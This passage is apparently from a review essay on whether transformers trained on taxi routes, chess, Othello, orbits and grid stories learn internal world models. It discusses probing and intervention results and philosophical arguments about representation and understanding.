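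The random-walk network's map contained many streets that do not exist. Some were labeled "northwest", for example, but ran east, and many would have needed flyovers to cross other streets.

As a control, the researchers took correct routes and changed one direction in 20% of them, which matched the share of the network's own routes that were invalid. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors are not isolated. However, the control doesn't cover a network that has the right map but loses track of its position on it. In an altered route, the directions after the changed one still continue from the correct intersection, whereas a network that has lost track of its position continues from a different one, and the algorithm has to add a nonexistent street to reach it.

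In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one and let it continue. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-path network's routes were valid. When they replaced 1% of its turns at random, 69% were valid, and when they replaced half, none were. The random-walk network produced far more valid routes under detours: 97% with half of its turns replaced at random, and 74% with three quarters replaced. When three quarters were replaced with the legal turn the network ranked lowest, instead of a random one, 51% were valid.

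Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformers are "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City" and that incoherent world models make networks fragile when a task changes slightly. They found similar problems in language models that solved seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was only 0.21. Networks can pass these tests, since an Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on distinction.

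The shortest-path networks did badly on every measure except those close to their training task, which is strong evidence against them. The random-walk network is harder to judge because it distinguished states almost perfectly and tolerated many detours, but failed half of the compression pairs and produced a tangled map.

### The map inside the random-walk network

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported findings from inside that network in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They argue that an illegal turn alone doesn't show whether the network's map is wrong or the network is using a correct map from the wrong position.

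The position probe averages the network's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracts the average over all intersections, which gives one direction per intersection in activation space. It then assigns each new activation to the intersection whose average is closest. The probe has no adjustable weights, so it has little capacity to compute the position on its own. At layer 18 of 48, it identified 99.7% of positions on new rides correctly. Its accuracy was at least 90% at 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections on those rides.

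They then tested whether the network uses this position. They chose two intersections, X and T, each one move from the destination but on different sides of it. After the taxi reached X, they subtracted X's direction from the activations and added T's, then checked whether the network chose the turn that leads from T to the destination. It did so in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% after edits with random intersections. Across the whole map, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of intersections, and in at least one scene for 99.3%.

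The edit is unlikely to have inserted the answer directly, because the correct turn depends on both the position and the destination, and the edit changed only the position.

The streets require a separate test, since a network could recognise every intersection without encoding how they connect. Beckmann and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They added an intersection's direction to otherwise averaged activations, gave the network a move and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%.
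- They trained a linear classifier for each move to predict, from an ordinary ride, which intersection that move would lead to. At intersections left out of its training, it was right 89.2% of the time.

In the terms used for grid tasks, these experiments test the update rule, while decoding the current intersection tests the state. The first experiment is more direct because the network itself carries out the move. In the second, the classifiers could be doing some of the geometry, particularly because the intersection directions also encode latitude and longitude. The researchers still prefer the second for comparing networks. As they trained a smaller network, its top-five score in the first experiment fell from 59.3% to 32.2% while its other abilities improved. They suspect the first experiment's setup is too artificial, because it supplies only one earlier position and the network normally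 uses several.

The experiments also show how the network tracks the taxi's position. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the position from the activations at all earlier moves lowered decoding accuracy from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing information about the taxi's moves lowered it only to 99.0%. Keeping only the last six positions gave 91.7%. The network therefore relies on the taxi's recent positions rather than adding up all the moves each time, even though it was never trained to report the taxi's position.

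The network's choice of turn also involves the compass bearing from the taxi to its destination, which a pair of directions in the activations encodes with a median error of 18 degrees. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this "goal compass", more than 99% of the network's turns were still legal, but the share of distant destinations it reached fell from 94% to 23%.

### How a good map produces illegal turns

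The neural network still makes illegal turns. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the sampling used to reconstruct the map, 8.5% of rides left the street network and 81% reached their destination.

They trace most of the illegal turns to the way the network stores positions. Its activations have 1,600 dimensions, but the directions for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 of them, so the directions overlap. On average, an intersection's direction is only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's.

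Overlap causes errors when the signal for the true position is weak. Let w be the strength of that signal and c the cosine of the angle between the true direction and a wrong one (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles). The wrong intersection gets a score of wc from the overlap alone, plus whatever noise r happens to lie along its direction. It beats the true one if

r > w(1 − c).

In one common type of failure, the median signal was 244 and the median cosine 0.38, so noise of about 150 would be enough to cause it. The researchers restored weak signals to 509, where it would take noise of about 315. Typical noise along one direction is around 50. With thousands of wrong intersections, noise three times that size is likely to occur somewhere, but noise six times that size is very unlikely.

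Many of these slips do no harm. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so the network often confuses them, and it can then recover its position from the earlier ones. A one-move test has a similar weakness, since it cannot distinguish cells 1 and 2 of the corridor, which also share their legal moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a follow-up to the taxi work, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) retrained networks on small new tasks and found that networks for simple lattice worlds and Othello tended to treat states with the same legal moves alike. They count this as a failure to learn the world model. The taxi network also groups intersections by their legal turns, but it still has directions that identify nearly every intersection.

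The position signal weakens most when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of positions on ordinary rides but 5.4% in the map test, where they accounted for 57% of the rides that left the streets. Training rides typically started 9 moves from their destination, compared with 32 in the map test.

Beckmann and colleagues sort 93.5% of the illegal turns into four types, but one type is a catch-all for every remaining case in which a clearly unrelated intersection has the strongest signal, which makes that share less impressive. Their repairs are better evidence, because removing the noise while keeping the true signal eliminated 63% to 90% of the probability of an illegal turn, depending on the type.

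They also added the true position's direction after every move and reran all three of the original tests:

| Test | Unaided | With true position added | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides that stay on the streets | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Rides that succeed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

A weak position signal therefore explains most of the errors in the map test but leaves many unexplained in the other two. Some of the remaining failures are unrelated to streets. In the detour test, for example, about 11% of the unaided rides stopped somewhere other than the destination. Adding the true position also gives the network considerable help, since it normally has to produce that signal itself.

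### The same intersection, but a failed test

The clearest disagreement between the two studies concerns compression. Vafa and colleagues interpret a failed pair as a failure to recognise that two routes lead to the same state. Beckmann and colleagues decoded the position from the network at the end of both routes in 146 pairs. The decoded position was the correct shared intersection for both routes in every pair, but 94 pairs failed the compression test.

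They suspected that the errors arose later, during the continuation. To check, they took two fixed routes of 12 moves to each of 60 intersections and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away and 0.167 when it was 61 to 99 moves away. Both routes still decoded to the right intersection in 419 of 420 cases.

More distant destinations require longer continuations, which give more chances to fail. The median length rose from 17 moves to 85, but if the risk per move had stayed the same, this would have lowered the score only to about 0.92. The risk per move must also have grown, and illegal turns did rise from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand moves.

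A failed pair is therefore poor evidence that the network placed the two routes at different intersections, but good evidence that it behaves inconsistently after them, which is what Vafa and colleagues defined the measure to detect. Even when the correct position can be decoded after both routes, the activations can still differ in ways that matter later. A transformer can attend to the whole of each route, and the signal for the same position can be stronger after one route than after the other.

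On a grid, a tester could separate these possibilities with two stories that both leave agent 1 at (3,7), facing north. The tester would add the same twenty lines to each story and decode the agent's cell after every line. If the decoded cells differed after the first added line, the network would not have merged the two histories. If they agreed at first and diverged around line 15, the network would have merged the histories and then lost track of the agent.

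### What each test measures

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on the shortest-path network, so the results can be set side by side:

| Test | What it measures | Random walks | Shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | having a distinct code for each place, and locating the taxi | 99.6% | 12.7% |
| Next intersection predicted by a classifier | the map (streets) | 89.2% | 23.5% |
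| Complete set of legal turns read from an intersection's code | the map (exits) | 99.4% | 18.1% |
| Edited position changes the turn in most scenes | using the position to choose a turn | 94.0% | 14.9% |
| Error when steering by the goal compass | choosing a turn towards the destination | 18.1° | 25.8° |
| Rides that stay on the streets | map, location and choice together | 91.5% | 71.7% |
| Rides that succeed despite detours | all three, on unusual routes | 63.1% | 0.0% |
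| Compression | agreement between whole continuations | 0.524 | 0.101 |

The shortest-path network has a weak map by every internal measure, which supports Vafa and colleagues' conclusion about it. Unfamiliar routes can't explain the decoding score, because the researchers tested each network on the kind of rides it was trained on. But the network's goal compass works fairly well, so it may find short routes by combining that compass with patterns in familiar streets.

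The network encodes more about position than the 12.7% suggests. A trained linear classifier found the right intersection 92.3% of the time in this network, about the same as in the 2024 study. However, the network does not have a clean, separate code for each place. The classifier's directions were also less effective for editing, changing the turn in 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for the averaged directions.

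Training data made the biggest difference, but other changes help too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained smaller networks on the random walks for six passes through the data, because performance had not leveled off after the single pass used in the original study. They also tried an extra training goal, predicting the network's next activations from its current activations and the next move, which rewards it for keeping an updatable state. With three quarters of turns replaced at random, the share of valid routes rose from 85% to 95%, and the reconstructed map had fewer invented streets, most of them short.

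Compression improved less, from 0.65 to 0.71. When Beckmann and colleagues measured the same two networks with the original code, they got 0.523 and 0.556, hardly better than the large network's score. But the two small networks lost their position a third and a sixth as often as the large one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several moves ahead improves both compression and resistance to rare detours on the shortest-path data.

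Compression scores can also be misleadingly high. Very early in training, one small network had a compression score of 0.404, although only 1.8% of its rides stayed on the streets. It scored this high because different histories led it to the same wrong continuations.

### Chess networks that ignore the decoded board

The taxi network uses the position that researchers can decode from it, but networks trained on other worlds may not. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves and looked for legal games that would make them play an illegal move. Their strongest opponent always chose the legal move that led the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

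The opponent was able to force illegal moves from all 24 networks. One of them had trained on ten million random games. Networks trained on large collections like this one made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games, but the opponent forced this network into an illegal move in 97.2% of 1,000 games. The adversarial detours from the taxi study caused an illegal move in 51.6% of games, fewer than the 67.3% for random legal moves, so withstanding such detours is not a very demanding test.

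The researchers also trained a linear classifier to decode the board and tried an opponent that chose moves to make the decoded board as wrong as possible. This worked less well than random moves. When this opponent did force an illegal move from the same network, the move was legal on the decoded board only 14% of the time.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board plays no causal role in choosing the next move. But they decoded it from the last layer, and edits to late layers failed even in the Othello networks, which do use the board. The taxi edits worked best at layer 11 of 48. A chess network could likewise use the board in its middle layers and leave an unused copy in the last layer.

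## From an accurate state to understanding

Claims that a network understands a simulated world go further than claims that it has a record of that world, or that it uses one. Laid out in steps, the argument from grid stories is:

1. The network gives correct answers about stories it has not seen.
2. Only a system with an accurate internal state could give those answers.
3. The network uses that state to answer.
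4. Using such a state amounts to understanding the world the story describes.

### New stories made of familiar parts

An "unseen" story in the first premise can be new as a whole even if the network has seen the relevant parts in training. The two-agent generator can produce about 5.4 trillion different ten-line stories (before removing moves that leave the grid), so a test story will almost never have appeared in training. However, the answer about agent 1 depends only on agent 1's own lines. In a ten-line story, these typically give a cell, a heading and three actions, which allow at most 291,600 combinations. A million training stories would contain most of these combinations, so a network could answer correctly about new stories by recognising combinations from training.

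Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a similar worry about language models. Sceptics argue that the models succeed by interpolating between cases close to their training examples and fail when they have to extrapolate beyond them. In a grid world, an experimenter can address this objection by generating stories unlike the training ones, with more lines or an unusual share of left turns. The entity network of 2016 was still usually right in stories four times as long as any in its training, and the stories' familiar parts can hardly explain that result.

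### Correct answers without a stored state

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every exchange in a giant database. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally such machines, because they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. For ten-line grid stories, though, someone could build Block's machine as a table of all the stories. With two bytes for each pair of answers, the table would be about 11 terabytes. For 20-line stories, it would need about 2 × 10²⁵ entries, far more than any computer could store.

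The table refutes the second premise as a general claim, but it would not fit in a small network. Shortcuts are a more serious objection, since they can fit in a network of reasonable size and give the right cell without computing the cells before it. The best reply is to weaken the premise and claim only that a network that names the correct cell must have computed that cell, by whatever method, by the time it answers. This weaker claim is true but nearly trivial, because the cell is the answer.

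Li, Viégas and Wattenberg try to exclude empty cases of this sort in their definition of a world model. Let w be the world, α the process that turns it into the network's input, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into activations. Let φ be a function that simplifies the world, for example to one agent's cell and heading. The activations contain a world model if some function g satisfies

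φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Applying g to the activations gives the same result as simplifying the world directly. The function g acts as a readout classifier, and both g and φ have to be simple.

They add two conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers it from the input, and "emergent" only if none recovers it from the output. In the two-agent task, a record of agent 1's final cell is not emergent when the question is about agent 1, because the network outputs that cell. A record of the heading would be emergent, because no answer includes it. Finding the heading in the entity network's slots would therefore be better evidence of a world model than another perfect score on locations.

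*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* instead frames the idea in terms of latent variables, the unobserved quantities that generate the data. On the grid, the cells and headings would be natural candidates.

### A match that the network exploits

Even a learned and emergent record might have no effect on what the network does. Philosophers face the same problem in theories of mental representation. Structuralists hold that a system represents something partly because relations among its internal states mirror relations among things outside it. According to Artiga (2026), they treat the use of this correspondence as a key feature of clear cases of representation. Artiga contrasts these cases with detectors. A unit that responds whenever an agent stands at a wall would be a detector. If neighbouring cells had similar codes and the network used that arrangement, the codes would be a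 structural representation.

Mirroring is too easy to find to count as representation on its own. Shea's *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) therefore also requires that the system use the mirroring. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, retells one of Shea's examples. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and there might be some way of pairing them with objects so that their hues mirror a relation among the objects. The hues would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

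Williams divides exploitation into two questions. The first is whether later processing responds to the relations among the internal states, and the second is whether the system succeeds because those relations match relations in the outside world. For example, distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that match wouldn't explain why the frog succeeds at anything.

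Interventions are the best reply to the objection that a network doesn't use its state, and the taxi network is a strong case. When Beckmann and colleagues edited its encoded position, its next turn usually changed to match the new position. They conclude that the network meets both the structural condition and the exploitation condition. By Williams's standard this conclusion is a little hasty, because the edit replaced one intersection's code with another's and did not test whether the network responds to relations between codes. Their street experiment comes closer to testing this, because the network itself produced the next intersection's code from the current intersection's code and a move. They also say they have not shown that the network uses the latitude and longitude contained in its codes.

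A network can also use a world model to different degrees. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model causally complete if it alone determines the network's output, but they also accept a weaker version that determines only one aspect of the output. They allow approximate matches too, and warn that these leave room for a network that combines a world model with unreliable rules of thumb, as they think the Othello network does.

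### Three imagined systems

Simple systems whose workings are fully known make it easier to judge whether having an accurate state and using it amounts to understanding.

The table of ten-line stories could store the complete final state in each row, including both agents' cells and headings. To answer a question about agent 1, the machine would find the story's row and copy agent 1's cell. It would be using an accurate state, and it would even pass an intervention test, because changing the cell in the row from (3,7) to (4,7) would change the answer. Yet few people would say that it understands the grid. The rows are independent, so correcting an error in one leaves the same error in all the others, and the table can't answer questions about a story with an eleventh line.

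The problem with the table of stories is that it has no state that carries over from one line to the next, not that it is a table. A different table could list the next state for every combination of one agent's state and action. This table would be the update rule itself. It would have 3,600 entries (400 states times nine actions), fit into a few kilobytes and handle stories of any length.

The second system stores each agent's heading and two running totals, and adds every displacement exactly. It never gives a wrong cell in the two-agent task. Its totals correspond to the layout of the grid, and it succeeds because of that correspondence, so by Shea's and Williams's criteria there is a good case that it represents the agents' positions. Anyone who accepts the last premise has to say that it also understands the grid.

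It seems better to say that the device represents positions without understanding the world they belong to. One could argue that it does understand that world, since there is so little to understand, but it has no record of the grid's edges. The two-agent stories can't reveal this gap because all their moves are legal. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same distinction in *The Vector Grounding Problem* when they say that a system can have internal states with representational content without having a mind or understanding language.

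The third system is a network that tracks both agents perfectly but can't answer a new kind of question, such as whether they are in the same row, even though their positions determine the answer. If training never included the words "same row", the failure may show only that the network doesn't know the phrase. A researcher could teach it the phrase with a hundred stories, each paired with the correct yes or no. If the network then answers correctly for cells that weren't in those stories, it is using the positions it tracks. If it learns only those hundred cases, it can use its record of positions only for the task it was originally trained on.

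The last premise is therefore false as it stands. An accurate state is better evidence of understanding when it also works for stories and questions beyond those that produced it. A defender of the argument could stop using the word "understanding". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think that asking whether a network "understands" its input leads to confusion, while asking whether it builds a world model gives researchers something to test. Others keep the word but find it hard to define. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) quotes the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on a test of this kind, as saying, "Even defining what understanding means was a challenge."

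Some critics would reject the premise however well the network answered new questions. Williams describes a thought experiment by Bender and Koller in which an octopus taps an underwater telegraph cable and learns to imitate one of the people using it. The octopus can reply to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and can't connect the word to one. The objection has less force on a grid, because "agent1" refers only to a few numbers in a simulator. But for the same reason, understanding those numbers would not give a network any understanding of real agents or places.

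### Many local rules

A network might also succeed by using many local rules, each of which works in some situations. Vafa and colleagues cite studies that found such "bags of heuristics" in an Othello network and in language models doing arithmetic. In the two-agent task, one rule could be that "moves-2" takes an agent facing north from (3,5) to (3,7). On a grid this small, a network with all 1,400 rules of this kind would give the same result for every move as a network with a general rule.

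Gaps in the training data would distinguish a network that has learned how the cells fit together from one that has learned only local rules. A researcher could remove every training story in which an agent moves directly from (3,5) to (3,7), then test the network on that move. The first kind of network could work out the result from other moves, such as two one-cell steps, but the second would have no rule for this move.

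### Carrying the structure into new tasks

Vafa and colleagues' 2025 study turned the short lesson into a measurement. They reasoned that a world model limits what a learner concludes from a few examples, so a network that sorts histories by state should meet the consistency requirement even in a new task.

To test this, they gave each state an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, retrained the network on 100 labelled histories and recorded its predictions for other histories. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. They then scored how consistently the network gives the same label to histories that share a state, and how well it separates histories with different states. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

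One of the test worlds is a line of five cells, on which an agent steps left, steps right or stays. After ordinary training, every network's top prediction for the next move was legal 100% of the time. The LSTM scored 0.78 for shared states and 0.92 for different ones. The transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68, compared with 0.27 and 0.74 for a transformer that had not trained on the line.

The Othello results are harder to interpret. Training on games left the transformer's score for shared states at about 0.70 and lowered its score for different states from 0.84 to 0.62. But when the researchers retrained it to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for a transformer without the earlier training. It must have used something it had already learned about the board. Vafa and colleagues combine the two scores into a ratio and report that it correlates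 with success on three such tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97. But the transformer without the earlier training does much better on that ratio, at 4.5 against 1.9.

Vafa and colleagues take their main example from physics. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to other kinds of motion. The researchers asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned such a law. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

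In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers retrained the network to output this force, giving it the correct value at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system. Its forces at the other points were poor.

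They then retrained it to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and ran an automatic search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. As a check, they applied a very simple method to the true states, estimating each force from the two most similar known cases. The same search, run on these estimates, found Newton's law in all five samples.

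This is strong evidence that the network did not organise its predictions around Newton's state. It is weaker evidence that the network had no model of the orbits, because an ellipse and a planet's place on it also determine where the planet goes next. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires the researcher to choose a world model in advance.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the input format. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, much as the two-agent task names each cell with an unrelated word. A linear readout of the vectors it had learned for these symbols recovered the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud.

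In their own, simpler simulation, they gave transformers plain numbers and added noise during training so that the networks learned to cope with their own errors. What the researchers could then read from the activations depended on how much of the past a network could use:

| Positions available | Readout of the ellipse (R²) | Readout of the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| last 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
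| last 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately but was less Newtonian. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues conclude that good prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

Their Newtonian result is less surprising than it looks. Over a short time step, the force on a planet is nearly proportional to its next position minus twice its current position plus its previous one. A network that receives two of these positions and must output the third can hardly avoid computing the force, so the force is barely emergent by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues also gave every star the same mass and relied on linear readouts. They did not retrain their network on forces, so we don't know whether it would pass the 2025 test.

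### Wrong answers from a network that has the state

A wrong answer does not prove that the state is missing, either. Millière and Buckner note that systems can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The taxi network made illegal turns even though its map was good. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) an orbit of 450 points with the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining values without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so the poor results show only that they didn't apply it.

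Failures can also be partial. When Vafa and colleagues retrained networks to output whole Othello boards, the boards often contained errors but still had exactly the right legal moves. Marking each board only as right or wrong would hide how much information about the game the network had kept.

On a grid, a later correct answer can show that the network had not lost the state when it made an earlier mistake. Suppose a network gives the wrong cell for agent 1 when asked after line 60, but the right one when asked after line 70 in a separate copy of the story. If the ten extra lines contain only turns and moves that would have been legal from many cells, they can't have restored a lost position, so at line 60 the network must still have had the position or the means to work it out. Two errors can cancel out, so a single case could be luck, but a regular pattern could not.

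Beckmann and colleagues suggest that researchers study a network's separate abilities instead of asking whether it has a world model. One of their smaller taxi networks developed the ability to pick legal turns and a sense of direction towards the destination before it could track position precisely. Halfway through training, a single verdict on whether that network had a world model would have been wrong about at least one of these abilities.

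### What the toy world leaves out

Some limits come from the grid itself, which has so few states that a network can learn its rules piece by piece. That would be impossible in a world with too many states to list. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect general-purpose systems to have at most "local" world models, which apply to some kinds of input but not to others.

The result of every action is also certain. If "moves-2" instead failed one time in ten, the best possible record after one such move from (3,5) facing north would be a 90% chance of (3,7) and a 10% chance of (3,5). The number of possible positions would grow with each further move. A network that handles the ordinary task perfectly may have no way to store this uncertainty.

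The reports are also perfect, so it is impossible to separate the world from the text about it. Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a language model relies on its internal states matching the world or matching the statistics of language. The researcher would adjust those states towards one or the other and see which adjustment improves the model's performance more. The experiment works only where the two differ, as they might if people mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. They never differ in a grid story, but they would if the story included lines reporting an agent's mistaken belief about where another agent is.

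Finally, the networks of 2016 and 2020 were trained on the same kind of question used to test them. This is an advantage on Williams's account, which defines a system's task by what its training rewarded, because the networks' task is then to report simulated positions. A language model trained only to predict text succeeds whenever it names the most likely next word, whether or not the result is true. But the networks' scores show only what a network can learn from many examples of one kind of question. They are no evidence that it would keep track of the agents without being trained to report their positions.
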